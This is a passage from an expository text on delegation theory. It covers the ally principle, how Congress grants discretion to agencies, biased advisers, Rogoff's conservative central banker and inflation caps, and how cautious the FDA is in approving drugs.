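All these rules work only if headquarters can interpret the record. Rejected products leave no results to check, so headquarters may mistake a manager's timidity for restraint and reward it.

The relationship must also be likely to continue. If headquarters would normally give the next decision a weight of 0.9 but there is a 40 per cent chance that the relationship ends first, the effective weight is 0.54, which is slightly too low to make the cap of 8 million credible at b = 0.2. When both sides know that a decision is the last, headquarters has no reason to preserve trust, and the manager can't earn more freedom for later decisions.

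Finally, the decisions must be similar in size. Otherwise, a manager could earn freedom by showing restraint on ten small products and then use that freedom on one that could bankrupt the company. Headquarters would then have no later decisions to offer or withhold, so it should keep irreversible decisions out of the running score, however good the manager's record.

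## Should the delegate share the principal's aims?

So far the expert's bias has been fixed. Under the ally principle, a principal who can choose among equally capable experts should pick the one whose aims are closest to the principal's own. The principal should also give more freedom to experts with closer aims.

A delegate with exactly the principal's aims does whatever the principal would do with the same information, so nobody else with that information can do better for the principal. In the standard example, as the bias b rises to 1/2, the principal's loss under the best cap, b² − 4b³/3, grows, and the range from which the expert actually chooses, b to 1 − b, shrinks.

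### Congress and its agencies

Political scientists have tested the principle mainly on laws that leave details to a government agency. The agency knows more than the legislature but may want a different policy. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) calls the resulting departure from the legislature's wishes "bureaucratic drift".

The best-known study is *Delegating Powers*, a 1999 book by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran. In their model, Congress writes a baseline policy into law and limits how far the agency may depart from it. The president appoints the head of the agency, so the agency's bias depends on how far the president and Congress disagree. Congress can also settle the details itself, but it must then rely on its own committees for information.

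In the standard example, the right limit on a factory's emissions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes a year, and the agency always wants a limit 10 tonnes too high. Congress does best by setting a baseline of 50 tonnes and letting the agency move the limit up to 40 tonnes either way. If a new president's appointee wants a limit 30 tonnes too high, Congress does best to allow only 20 tonnes either way. As with the factory manager, the best amount of discretion falls with disagreement and rises with uncertainty. Laussel and Long (2019) prove a similar result about uncertainty for voters who set limits on a future politician without knowing what that politician will want.

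To measure discretion, Epstein and O'Halloran calculated the share of each law's major provisions that gave authority to the executive. They then reduced this share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as deadlines, spending limits and reporting duties. For example, if 16 of a law's 40 major provisions delegate authority and the law contains 7 of the 14 constraints, its score is 0.4 × (1 − 7/14) = 0.2. Their data cover 247 significant laws from 1947 to 1992, according to Lavertu (2013), who calls the measure imperfect but by far the best in its coverage of policy issues.

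*The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) summarises findings that Congress delegated less under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress, and that individual legislators were less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party. Epstein and O'Halloran contrast tax law, which Congress writes in great detail, with airline safety, which it leaves largely to an agency because the subject is technical and wins legislators little credit.

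These results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts more than its size. A change in the score doesn't show how far policy moved, because one broad provision can matter more than thirty narrow ones. Divided government is also only a rough stand-in for bias, and it may change which laws pass as well as how much discretion they give. Congress also sometimes delegates to an opponent. For example, a Republican Congress passed the Line Item Veto Act in 1996, under a Democratic president. The Act, discussed in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999), gave the president unprecedented power to cancel spending items and some tax benefits, but the Supreme Court later struck it down.

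### What later studies found

A legislature that distrusts an agency can write longer and more precise laws. In *The Design of Laws across Separation of Powers Systems*, Huber and Shipan (2012) explain the level of detail by four factors: conflict with the agency, conflict between the two legislative chambers, the legislature's capacity to write detailed laws, and its other means of controlling the agency, such as the courts. Chambers in conflict may be unable to agree on precise wording, and a legislature with few staff and low pay may have to leave discretion to an agency it distrusts.

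Huber and Shipan's case study of Michigan supports the view that divided government affects delegation. Their comparison of state laws on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, is harder to interpret. Jo points out that they add two estimated effects without reporting how the estimates are correlated, so readers can't tell how reliable the total is. Jo also cites a study by Craig Volden of state welfare laws from 1935 to 1996, which found no link between delegation and divided government.

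Computer analysis of legal texts gives the principle more support. In research summarised by PoliSciData, American states delegated more to governors under unified government and gave more specific instructions to more independent agencies. But Congress can also respond to a hostile president by choosing another delegate. Farhang (2021) finds that, as the parties polarised, Congress put more regulatory policy into fewer laws and increasingly designed those laws to limit presidential and agency power. It also wrote the policy in more detail when it relied on courts and lawsuits to supplement or replace agencies.

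In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading as they had before. Congress can still grant discretion explicitly, but it can no longer count on vague wording to do so. In January 2025, a federal appeals court relied on the decision to strike down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Five months later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld the same agency's explicit power to set charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. It did so even though five of its current members had signalled a wish to limit delegation, according to the Cato Institute's *Restoring Representative Government*. These rulings make vague wording a less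 reliable measure of agencies' discretion, but they don't show how much that discretion has fallen overall.

Most of this evidence concerns how much freedom an agency gets, which can differ from how much the legislature likes having that agency. Jo describes a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which agencies are bad at carrying out their own decisions. An agency that may break the rules by accident has less reason to try to follow them, so the legislature may have to allow a wider range of actions to make compliance worthwhile for an agency whose aims are far from its own. The legislature would still prefer an agency with closer aims, even though it would give that agency less freedom.

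### When the closest delegate is not the best

In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) show that surprisingly few such results depend on the principal being risk-averse. A fully informed agency can adjust for every shock, so the outcome always misses the principal's ideal by exactly b, the agency's bias. Any principal who prefers smaller misses therefore prefers the agency with the smaller b, however steeply losses rise with the size of the miss.

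Many of these models depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain. If familiar policies have predictable effects and new ones don't, an agency's preference for new policies can matter as much as its distance from the principal. The principle of choosing the agency whose aims are closest to the principal's can also fail when agencies differ in skill. Suppose one agency wants emissions limits 5 tonnes higher than the principal does and makes forecasting errors with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes, while another wants limits 10 tonnes higher but makes no errors. The average squared miss is 25 + 225 = 250 for the closer agency and 100 for the more distant one.

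A small bias sometimes does no harm, for example when the right factory budget can only be 2 or 8 million euros and headquarters permits only those two sums. Anesi and Seidmann find that, with a finite number of states, the ally principle fails for small changes in an intermediate bias.

Jo gives a different reason to choose a more distant head for an agency. Career staff draft policies, and changing a draft takes the head time and effort. Suppose Congress wants an emissions limit of 50 tonnes, the staff want 20, and the head changes a draft only when it is more than 10 tonnes from his or her ideal. If the head also wants 50 tonnes, the staff can propose 40 and get it. If the head wants 60, the staff have to propose 50, which is what Congress wanted. Congress should therefore choose a head who disagrees with the staff more than Congress does. A later article, *The Importance of Bureaucratic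 Hierarchy*, confirms that hierarchy is enough to undermine the ally principle, at least for choosing the head.

Real principals sometimes give power to people who disagree with them. In *Delegating to Enemies*, the legal scholars Gersen and Vermeule (2012) find many cases in history and institutional practice. These cases show that the rule of choosing an ally has exceptions, but any of them might reflect a shortage of capable allies or a political bargain rather than a benefit from the disagreement.

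### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

An adviser who disagrees with the principal may work harder to find evidence. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik showed this in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), where the adviser and the principal want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts.

Suppose headquarters thinks the right budget is probably about 5 million euros, and an adviser thinks it is about 7 million. Both put the standard deviation at 2 million. Headquarters invests the right amount if the adviser finds conclusive evidence, and 5 million otherwise. Without that evidence, an adviser who agreed with headquarters would expect an average squared error of 4, but this adviser expects 4 + 2² = 8. Evidence is therefore worth twice as much to the adviser who disagrees.

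A difference in aims does not make an adviser work harder here. An adviser who wants 2 million more than the right budget expects a squared miss of 8 without evidence and 4 with it, so evidence is worth only 4, the same as to an ally. The adviser with a different opinion works harder because he or she expects the evidence to change headquarters' mind.

The drawback is that evidence is often inconclusive, so headquarters and the adviser may still disagree after seeing it. The adviser may therefore hide findings that favour a smaller budget. When the adviser has nothing to show, headquarters becomes suspicious and invests less than 5 million, which gives the adviser another reason to search. *Optimally Biased Expertise* points out that the result assumes effort only raises the chance of learning the truth. An adviser who could choose what to look for might gather different evidence, rather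 than more, to persuade headquarters.

In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, the delegate chooses what to investigate. Suppose a president must choose between a carbon tax and green subsidies, and is 80 per cent sure that the tax is better. The president appoints a minister from candidates whose opinions are publicly known. All of them want the better policy, but investigating takes effort. A minister who is also 80 per cent sure of the tax sees little point in a long investigation. An undecided minister would investigate more, but would choose subsidies on weaker evidence than the president thinks wise.

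The best minister leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. With two policies and equal losses from both mistakes, the best minister's odds are the square root of the president's, as long as such a minister finds it worthwhile to investigate. The president's odds are 4 to 1, so the minister's should be 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent for the tax. If the cost of information is such that ministers investigate until they are five-sixths sure, the results are:

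| Minister's initial confidence in the tax | Chooses the tax when it is better | Chooses subsidies when they are better | Right overall, by the president's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (same as the president) | 99% | 21% | 83.3% |
| 67% | 94% | 63% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 83% | 83% | 83.3% |
| 33% | 63% | 94% | 68.8% |

The minister at 67 per cent makes a quarter fewer mistakes than the like-minded one, because he or she is three times as likely to notice when subsidies are better. *Optimally Biased Expertise* finds that the same minister is also the best choice when the president keeps the decision and only asks for a recommendation. A suitable difference in preferences, or payments that depend on the chosen policy, could have the same effect as the difference in beliefs.

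### Choosing a biased delegate or tolerating one

A principal should choose a biased delegate on purpose only if that delegate would do better than an equally able ally. Superior skill is a reason to tolerate bias only when no equally skilled ally is available, because the skilled agency with a 10-tonne bias would do even better without it. Jo's agency head would do better than an equally able ally, but Congress chooses that head so that the agency as a whole will act like an ally.

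Tolerating a bias can also make sense when reducing it is expensive. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, considers a principal who can pay for training or oversight that changes how an agent decides between two options. The principal should either do nothing or do just enough to change the decision. In the earlier example, the child-protection agency has a cutoff of 30 per cent and the social worker has a cutoff of 50 per cent. For a family at 40 per cent, the agency need only lower the worker's cutoff to 40 per cent. For a family at 60 per cent, it need do nothing, because the worker will investigate anyway.

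The best reason to deliberately choose a delegate who disagrees with the principal is to motivate investigation, but this reason holds only if someone other than the principal bears the burden of the extra work. In the example of the two policies, if the right decision is worth 1, the like-minded minister puts effort worth 0.03 into investigating and the less certain one puts in 0.12. The extra effort of 0.09 exceeds the 0.04 gained from greater accuracy, so a president who had to compensate ministers for their effort would prefer the ally.

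The president must also choose a minister whose opinion differs in the right direction. Any minister between 50 and 80 per cent sure of the tax does better than the ally, but the minister who is only 33 per cent sure does worse than the president would by choosing the tax without any investigation. Candidates who want the job have a reason to misstate their opinions, so it is hard to select one with the right degree of doubt. For the biased, initially uninformed expert that Ball and Gao study, even the ideal bias brings only a tiny gain. These models support appointing someone who leans the principal's way but is open to persuasion, and they give no general reason to appoint an opponent.

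The ally principle also assumes that nobody outside the relationship changes their behaviour because of who the delegate is. Central banks are the standard exception, because firms and workers set prices and wages based on what they expect the bank to do.

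## When does it pay to appoint someone more cautious? The case of central banks

A government that controls monetary policy can end up with more inflation than anyone wants, even if it shares the public's aims exactly. It can do better by handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This helps because the government has difficulty keeping its promises, which economists call a commitment problem. The banker need not know more or investigate harder than the government.

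### Why promises of low inflation fail

Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent whenever inflation turns out as people expected. Firms and workers agree wages a year ahead. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people, so each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government and the public would both like 3 per cent unemployment and no inflation, and both lose

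(unemployment − 3)² + (inflation)².

Zero here stands for whatever rate of inflation is best.

The government promises zero inflation. If people believe it, the government can create 1.5 per cent inflation, bring unemployment down to 4.5 per cent and cut the loss from 9 to 4.5. People who foresee this will expect 1.5 per cent, and the government will then prefer 2.25 per cent. The government stops gaining from a further surprise only when people expect 3 per cent inflation and get it. Unemployment is then still 6 per cent, and the loss is 18 instead of 9.

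Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that choosing the best policy in each situation can lead to this result. They compare it to building on a flood plain. A government may prefer that nobody live there, but once people have built houses, it will want to protect them with dams. People expect this, so they build. A law against building would prevent the problem, but people would not believe a promise not to build dams.

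The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a general formula for average inflation. It equals the gap between normal and desired unemployment, times the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment, divided by the weight the government puts on inflation. A government that cares more about unemployment therefore gets more inflation without creating extra jobs.

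Governments have another reason to create surprise inflation, which is that it reduces the real value of public debt, as Barro and Gordon (1983) point out in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The United States owed about 1 trillion dollars in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about 10 billion dollars to the government.

Barro and Gordon also ask whether concern for its reputation could keep a government honest. In their model, people who catch the government breaking its promise expect high inflation for one year and then trust it again. The government's benefit from a surprise rises in proportion to the surprise. If δ is the weight it puts on next year, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is

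(inflation without a promise) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

If inflation without a promise would be 3 per cent, the lowest inflation a government can credibly promise is about 0.16 per cent when its discount factor δ is 0.9, and 1 per cent when δ is 0.5. Reputation therefore helps least when a government cares little about the future, for example because it expects to lose office. If the public distrusted the government for longer after a broken promise, the government could credibly promise lower inflation.

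### Rogoff's conservative banker

The government could write zero inflation into law, but it could not then respond to shocks. Suppose a shock such as a rise in oil prices adds ε points to unemployment, where ε averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. Everyone sees the shock, but only after wages are set, so only monetary policy can still respond.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does. Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expect and w for the banker's weight on inflation, which is 1 for society. The banker minimises

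(3 − (π − πᵉ) + ε)² + wπ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + w)π = 3 + πᵉ + ε. People predict inflation correctly on average, so πᵉ = 3/w, and

π = 3/w + ε/(1 + w).

The first term is average inflation and the second is the response to the shock. A larger w reduces both. Society wants the first reduction but not the second. Its expected loss is

9 + 9/w² + 4(1 + w²)/(1 + w)²,

and the best weight satisfies

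9/w³ = 4(w − 1)/(1 + w)³.

The left side measures the benefit of lower average inflation, and the right side measures the harm from a weaker response to shocks. At w = 1 the right side is zero, because a banker with society's aims already responds to shocks as society would like. A little extra caution therefore does almost no harm and always helps. When w is very large, the right side is larger than the left, so the best weight is finite, and here it is about 5.

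| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Unemployment after a shock of 2 points | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's aims (w = 1) | 3% | 7% | 20 |
| Conservative banker (w = 5) | 0.6% | 7.7% | 12.2 |
| Law requiring zero inflation | 0% | 8% | 13 |
| Government that can keep any promise | 0% | 7% | 11 |

The ally principle fails here because the banker who shares society's aims produces the largest loss. But a government that could keep any promise would have no reason to choose a banker with different aims. It would promise to keep average inflation at zero and let inflation vary by half of each shock, and a banker with society's aims and the same power to commit would do the same.

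The right amount of caution depends on the economy. If shocks were twice as large, the best weight in this example would fall from about 5 to about 2.5. If their standard deviation exceeded about 4.2 points, a law requiring zero inflation would be worse than a banker with society's aims. *Optimal Central Bank Conservativeness in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling, 2000) likewise finds that the banker should be more conservative when normal unemployment is higher and less conservative when shocks are larger.

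The appointment must also be hard to reverse. Once people expect 0.6 per cent inflation, the government would prefer 1.8 per cent even in a year without a shock. If it could freely replace the banker at that point, people would expect it to do so, and average inflation would return to 3 per cent.

### Contracts, targets and overrides

In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed a contract to lower average inflation without weakening the response to shocks, by penalising the banker in proportion to inflation. In the example, a banker with society's aims who loses an extra 6 for each point of inflation chooses π = ε/2, the ideal policy. The penalty works like the charge that would correct the factory manager's bias.

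Such contracts are rare in practice. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, cite work by Persson and Tabellini on the many reasons governments may find these contracts difficult or impossible to use.

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, shows that a government can remove the bias by setting an inflation target below the best rate instead of using the penalty. In the example, the target has to be 3 points too low, so if the best rate is 2 per cent, the government tells the bank to aim for −1 per cent and the bank delivers 2 per cent on average. This beats Rogoff's banker because the bank still responds fully to shocks. But the bank overshoots its target in most years, which might be hard to explain to the public. The government could get the same result in this example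 by telling the bank to aim for 6 per cent unemployment instead of 3.

These remedies work less well when the temptation varies. If high unemployment tends to last, the bank is more tempted to create inflation in some years than in others, and a constant target or penalty removes only the average bias. Svensson finds that the government should then combine a conservative banker with a target that changes with conditions. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reach a similar conclusion when wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts.

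Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government should appoint a conservative banker but keep the power to overrule the banker, with a penalty to itself for doing so. Suppose people expect 0.6 per cent inflation. Overruling a banker with w = 5 would reduce society's loss by about 7 after a shock that adds 2 points to unemployment, and by about 20 after a shock that adds 6. If the government's penalty is 15, it would overrule the banker only after the larger shock. The banker can foresee this and will allow just enough extra inflation after a large shock to avoid being overruled.

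The cost of an override is hard to set because it depends largely on how the public reacts. In a later article, Lohmann observes that Rogoff in effect treats the political cost of overriding the bank as infinite, while Adam Posen treats it as zero. Lohmann argues that people punish some breaches of an institution's independence and ignore others.

### A cap for a bank that knows more

In all these models the public can see the shock. The problem is harder when the bank has private information, because it can always say that conditions justify more inflation. Athey and colleagues (2005) concluded that the law should cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate below the cap.

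Their main example resembles the one above, except that the shock affects the harm done by inflation. Suppose that only the bank learns which inflation rate would do the least harm this year, and that this rate is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 6 per cent. Society's loss is the square of the distance between inflation and that rate, plus the square of the distance between actual and desired unemployment. If the bank could commit itself, it would choose inflation between 0 and 4 per cent, averaging 2 per cent.

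The commitment problem is more severe when the gap between normal and desired unemployment is larger. Solving the equation that Athey and colleagues give for the best cap produces these results:

| Unemployment gap (points) | Average inflation with no cap | Best cap | How often the cap binds | Average inflation with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | none needed | never | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 21% of years | 2.3% |
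| 1.5 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 50% of years | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 82% of years | 2.3% |
| 4 or more | 6.0% or more | 2.0% | always | 2.0% |

As with the factory manager's budget, a larger bias calls for a lower cap, and a large enough bias leaves the bank no discretion. But this cap also lowers inflation in years when it does not bind, because it lowers the inflation people expect. With a gap of 1.5 points, a bank without a cap always chooses 1.5 points too much inflation. The cap reduces this excess to 1 point in the years when the bank chooses freely. Society's expected loss is 6.0 with the cap, 7.2 without it and 7.6 if the law fixes inflation at 2 per cent.

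The best cap does not depend on the bank's record. A principal can often motivate an agent by offering more freedom later, but here the bank and society have the same aims apart from the commitment problem, so punishing the bank also harms society. This result requires a condition on the distribution of the bank's information that the uniform distribution meets. Athey and colleagues give examples where the condition fails and the rule should depend on the bank's past reports. Such a rule may also be better if the public later gets some evidence of what the bank knew.

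This gives a rationale for inflation targeting, in which a government or central bank announces a target and the bank decides how to meet it. Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called this constrained discretion. With a gap of 1.5 points, the bank in the example always chooses a rate between 1 and 3 per cent, so the government could announce that range instead of a cap. Canada uses the same range, although the model's numbers are only illustrative. Athey and colleagues add that the range should change with public information and that the law may need an escape clause for unforeseen events.

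Unlike this cap, real targets usually guard against inflation that is too low as well as too high. The bottom of the model's range is just the lowest inflation rate the bank would ever choose. Real central banks also control inflation imperfectly, so they can miss a target even when they try to meet it. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter of explanation when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target.

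The case for discretion also depends on how much the bank knows that others don't. Athey and colleagues cite a study by Christina and David Romer as possible evidence that the US Federal Reserve has significant private information. Athey and colleagues argue that if central banks in advanced countries have little such information, they should follow fairly strict rules.

### Does independence lower inflation?

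Many governments made their central banks more independent in the 1990s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew heavily on this research, and says the reforms were arguably an important reason for the low inflation that followed.

The early evidence came from comparing countries. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared measures of central bank independence with inflation in 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment.

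This supports the prediction that independence lowers inflation without raising average unemployment, but it gives less support to Rogoff's explanation. In the example above, the conservative banker raises the standard deviation of unemployment from 1 to about 1.7 points. Alesina and Summers found no sign of such a trade-off. Independent banks may face a target closer to Svensson's, or their countries may have had smaller shocks.

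The comparison also doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation. *Central bank independence* (2005), a survey for the *New Palgrave Dictionary*, notes that critics raise this objection. A public that strongly dislikes inflation, as Germans did after the hyperinflation of the 1920s, may create an independent bank and also punish any government that lets prices rise. Legal measures of independence can also miss informal pressure on the bank.

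Studies of inflation targeting have a similar problem. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this, they found no clear benefit from targeting. Woodford, in *Inflation Targeting and Optimal Monetary Policy*, describes a worldwide trend toward greater emphasis on controlling inflation, including in countries without targets. If those countries copied the policy without announcing a target, such comparisons would understate its effect.

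Inflation rose sharply after 2021 even where central banks were independent and aimed for 2 per cent. It peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6 per cent in the euro area and 11.1 per cent in Britain that October. By December 2023 it had fallen to 3.4, 2.9 and 4.0 per cent, while American unemployment was only 3.7 per cent. The commitment problem would keep inflation high year after year rather than raise it temporarily. The pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine were large shocks, and even an ideal policy would have let them raise inflation somewhat. But the peaks were so far above target that the banks may also have misjudged the shocks or responded too late, and being more cautious about inflation does not correct a bad forecast.

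In Turkey, President Erdoğan, who favoured low interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19 per cent in September 2021 to 9 per cent in November 2022, and official inflation reached about 85 per cent in October 2022. Turkey faced the same rise in world energy prices as other countries, so energy prices alone cannot explain why its inflation was so much higher. The case fits the prediction that a banker's caution is of little use if the government can easily replace the banker. It is weaker evidence for the commitment problem itself, because Erdoğan also argued, contrary to most economists, that high interest rates cause inflation.

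## What does drug approval show about a cautious regulator?

In Rogoff's model, the government gains by appointing a central banker more cautious than the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and its critics believe it is already more cautious than the public should want. The evidence is mixed, since the FDA has been strict with some drugs and lenient with others. Its standards also affect how much companies find out about their drugs.

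### What Congress delegates

Congress is the principal and the FDA is the agent. Congress sets the legal standard for approving a drug. Since 1962, that standard has required companies to show that a drug is safe and to show in well-controlled trials that it works. The FDA's scientists then judge whether the evidence meets the standard.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) describes how the agency gained this authority. A 1906 law punished companies for mislabelling medicines but let them sell what they liked. In 1938, after about 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. Both the 1938 and 1962 laws were responses to harm caused by a drug rather than to deaths among people waiting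 for one.

The FDA either approves or rejects a drug, so Congress can't limit it with a cap. But the FDA can also delay its decision. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained about slow approvals rather than rejections. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and in return the FDA aims to meet deadlines, now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

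### Why the agency might be too cautious

Journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved, but nobody can say which patients a good drug would have saved had the FDA not delayed it. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, describes these patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard".

Suppose that approving a harmful drug does as much damage as rejecting a good one. A regulator who counts both kinds of damage in full approves any drug that is more likely to be good than harmful. A regulator who is blamed for all the damage from approving harmful drugs, but only a fifth of the damage from rejecting good ones, approves a drug only if it is at least about 83 per cent likely to be good.

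The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that concern for its reputation explains the FDA's behaviour. The agency's power depends on doctors, companies and politicians trusting its judgement. Approving a dangerous drug damages that trust for a long time, while waiting usually brings more information. But the agency also wants a reputation for acting promptly, especially when patients are organised and newspapers cover their disease. Carpenter's account therefore predicts that caution will vary between diseases, whereas the simple argument about invisible victims predicts too much caution for all of them.

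### Has the agency been too strict?

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known early test in 1973. He used data from before the 1962 law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from about 41 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, far below his prediction. He found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that it hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

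This design can't separate the law's effect from other changes after 1962. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful even without a new law, and the easiest discoveries might have run out. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law at first. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States but also about threefold in Britain. The law probably reduced innovation, but by less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

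Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead calculated how strict the agency ought to be. By convention, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck, whatever the disease. They looked for the chance that would minimise the expected harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, including harm during the trial.

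Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. Each disease gets a severity score between 0 and 1, based on deaths and disability per patient. The same method gives the side effects of medical treatment a score of 0.07. If effective and ineffective drugs are equally likely, minimising the harm for a trial of a given size gives

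pass mark = d/2 − ln(C)/d.

The pass mark is the result a drug must achieve, measured in standard errors, and d is the true effect of an effective drug in the same units. C is the harm from rejecting an effective drug divided by the harm from approving an ineffective one. More severe diseases have a higher C and a lower pass mark.

Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so C is about 10. With the best trial size of 1,027 patients in each group, d is about 2.8 and the pass mark is about 0.6. An ineffective drug would reach that by luck more than a quarter of the time. Some of the results are:

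| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 per cent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

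These figures assume that half of all tested drugs work. If only one in ten did, the formula would give about 8.5 per cent for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size, still well above 2.5 per cent. The conclusion therefore still holds for the deadliest diseases, but the usual limit would be too lenient for Alzheimer's disease. However, the FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. An ineffective drug passes two independent trials only once in 1,600 attempts, so the agency's real standard has often been much stricter than 2.5 per cent.

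The calculation also assumes that companies would test the same drugs whatever the standard. If a useless drug had a 2.5 per cent chance of approval, a company that knew its drug was useless would gain on average from testing it only if approval were worth more than 40 times the price of the trial. At 27.9 per cent, approval would need to be worth only about 3.6 times the price of the trial. A lenient standard could therefore lead companies to test worse drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses estimates of trial costs and drug profits to study how such incentives affect the share of approved drugs that don't work.

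### What happens just before a deadline

A deadline can push even a cautious agency towards approval. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, anyone can see that the agency has missed a deadline, and Congress can quickly cut its funding, but the damage from a hurried decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce their figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out several warnings but found errors in the FDA's records too. In the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved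 near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result considerably. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since reviewers are more likely to take until the deadline when a drug's data are puzzling. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug division, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency could always refuse a drug if it had doubts.

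Carpenter and colleagues used more years of data and again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more problems later. They suggest that reviewers had too little time just before the deadline to discuss risks and write warnings. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant effect. Nardinelli had an interest in the answer as an FDA economist, as Carpenter did in defending earlier work. The evidence shows that deadlines affect when the agency decides, but it is unclear whether they make the decisions worse. Any increase in safety problems would also have to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got good drugs sooner.

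### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions on weaker evidence. Under accelerated approval, a company can get a drug approved by showing that it improves a measure, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better.

Accelerated approval gives the regulator an option between approval and rejection. It suits drugs whose approval is easy to reverse, but reversal can be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency didn't withdraw the approval until 2023. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani study how a regulator should combine testing before approval with withdrawal afterwards in *Regulation with Experimentation*. If withdrawal takes years,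 the regulator has more reason to require more evidence first. In 2022 Congress made withdrawal quicker and let the FDA require companies to start the trial that would confirm a drug's benefit before approval.

The FDA's most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, in June 2021. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail, and a later analysis found a benefit in only one of them. None of the agency's outside advisers voted that this trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three advisers resigned over the decision, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

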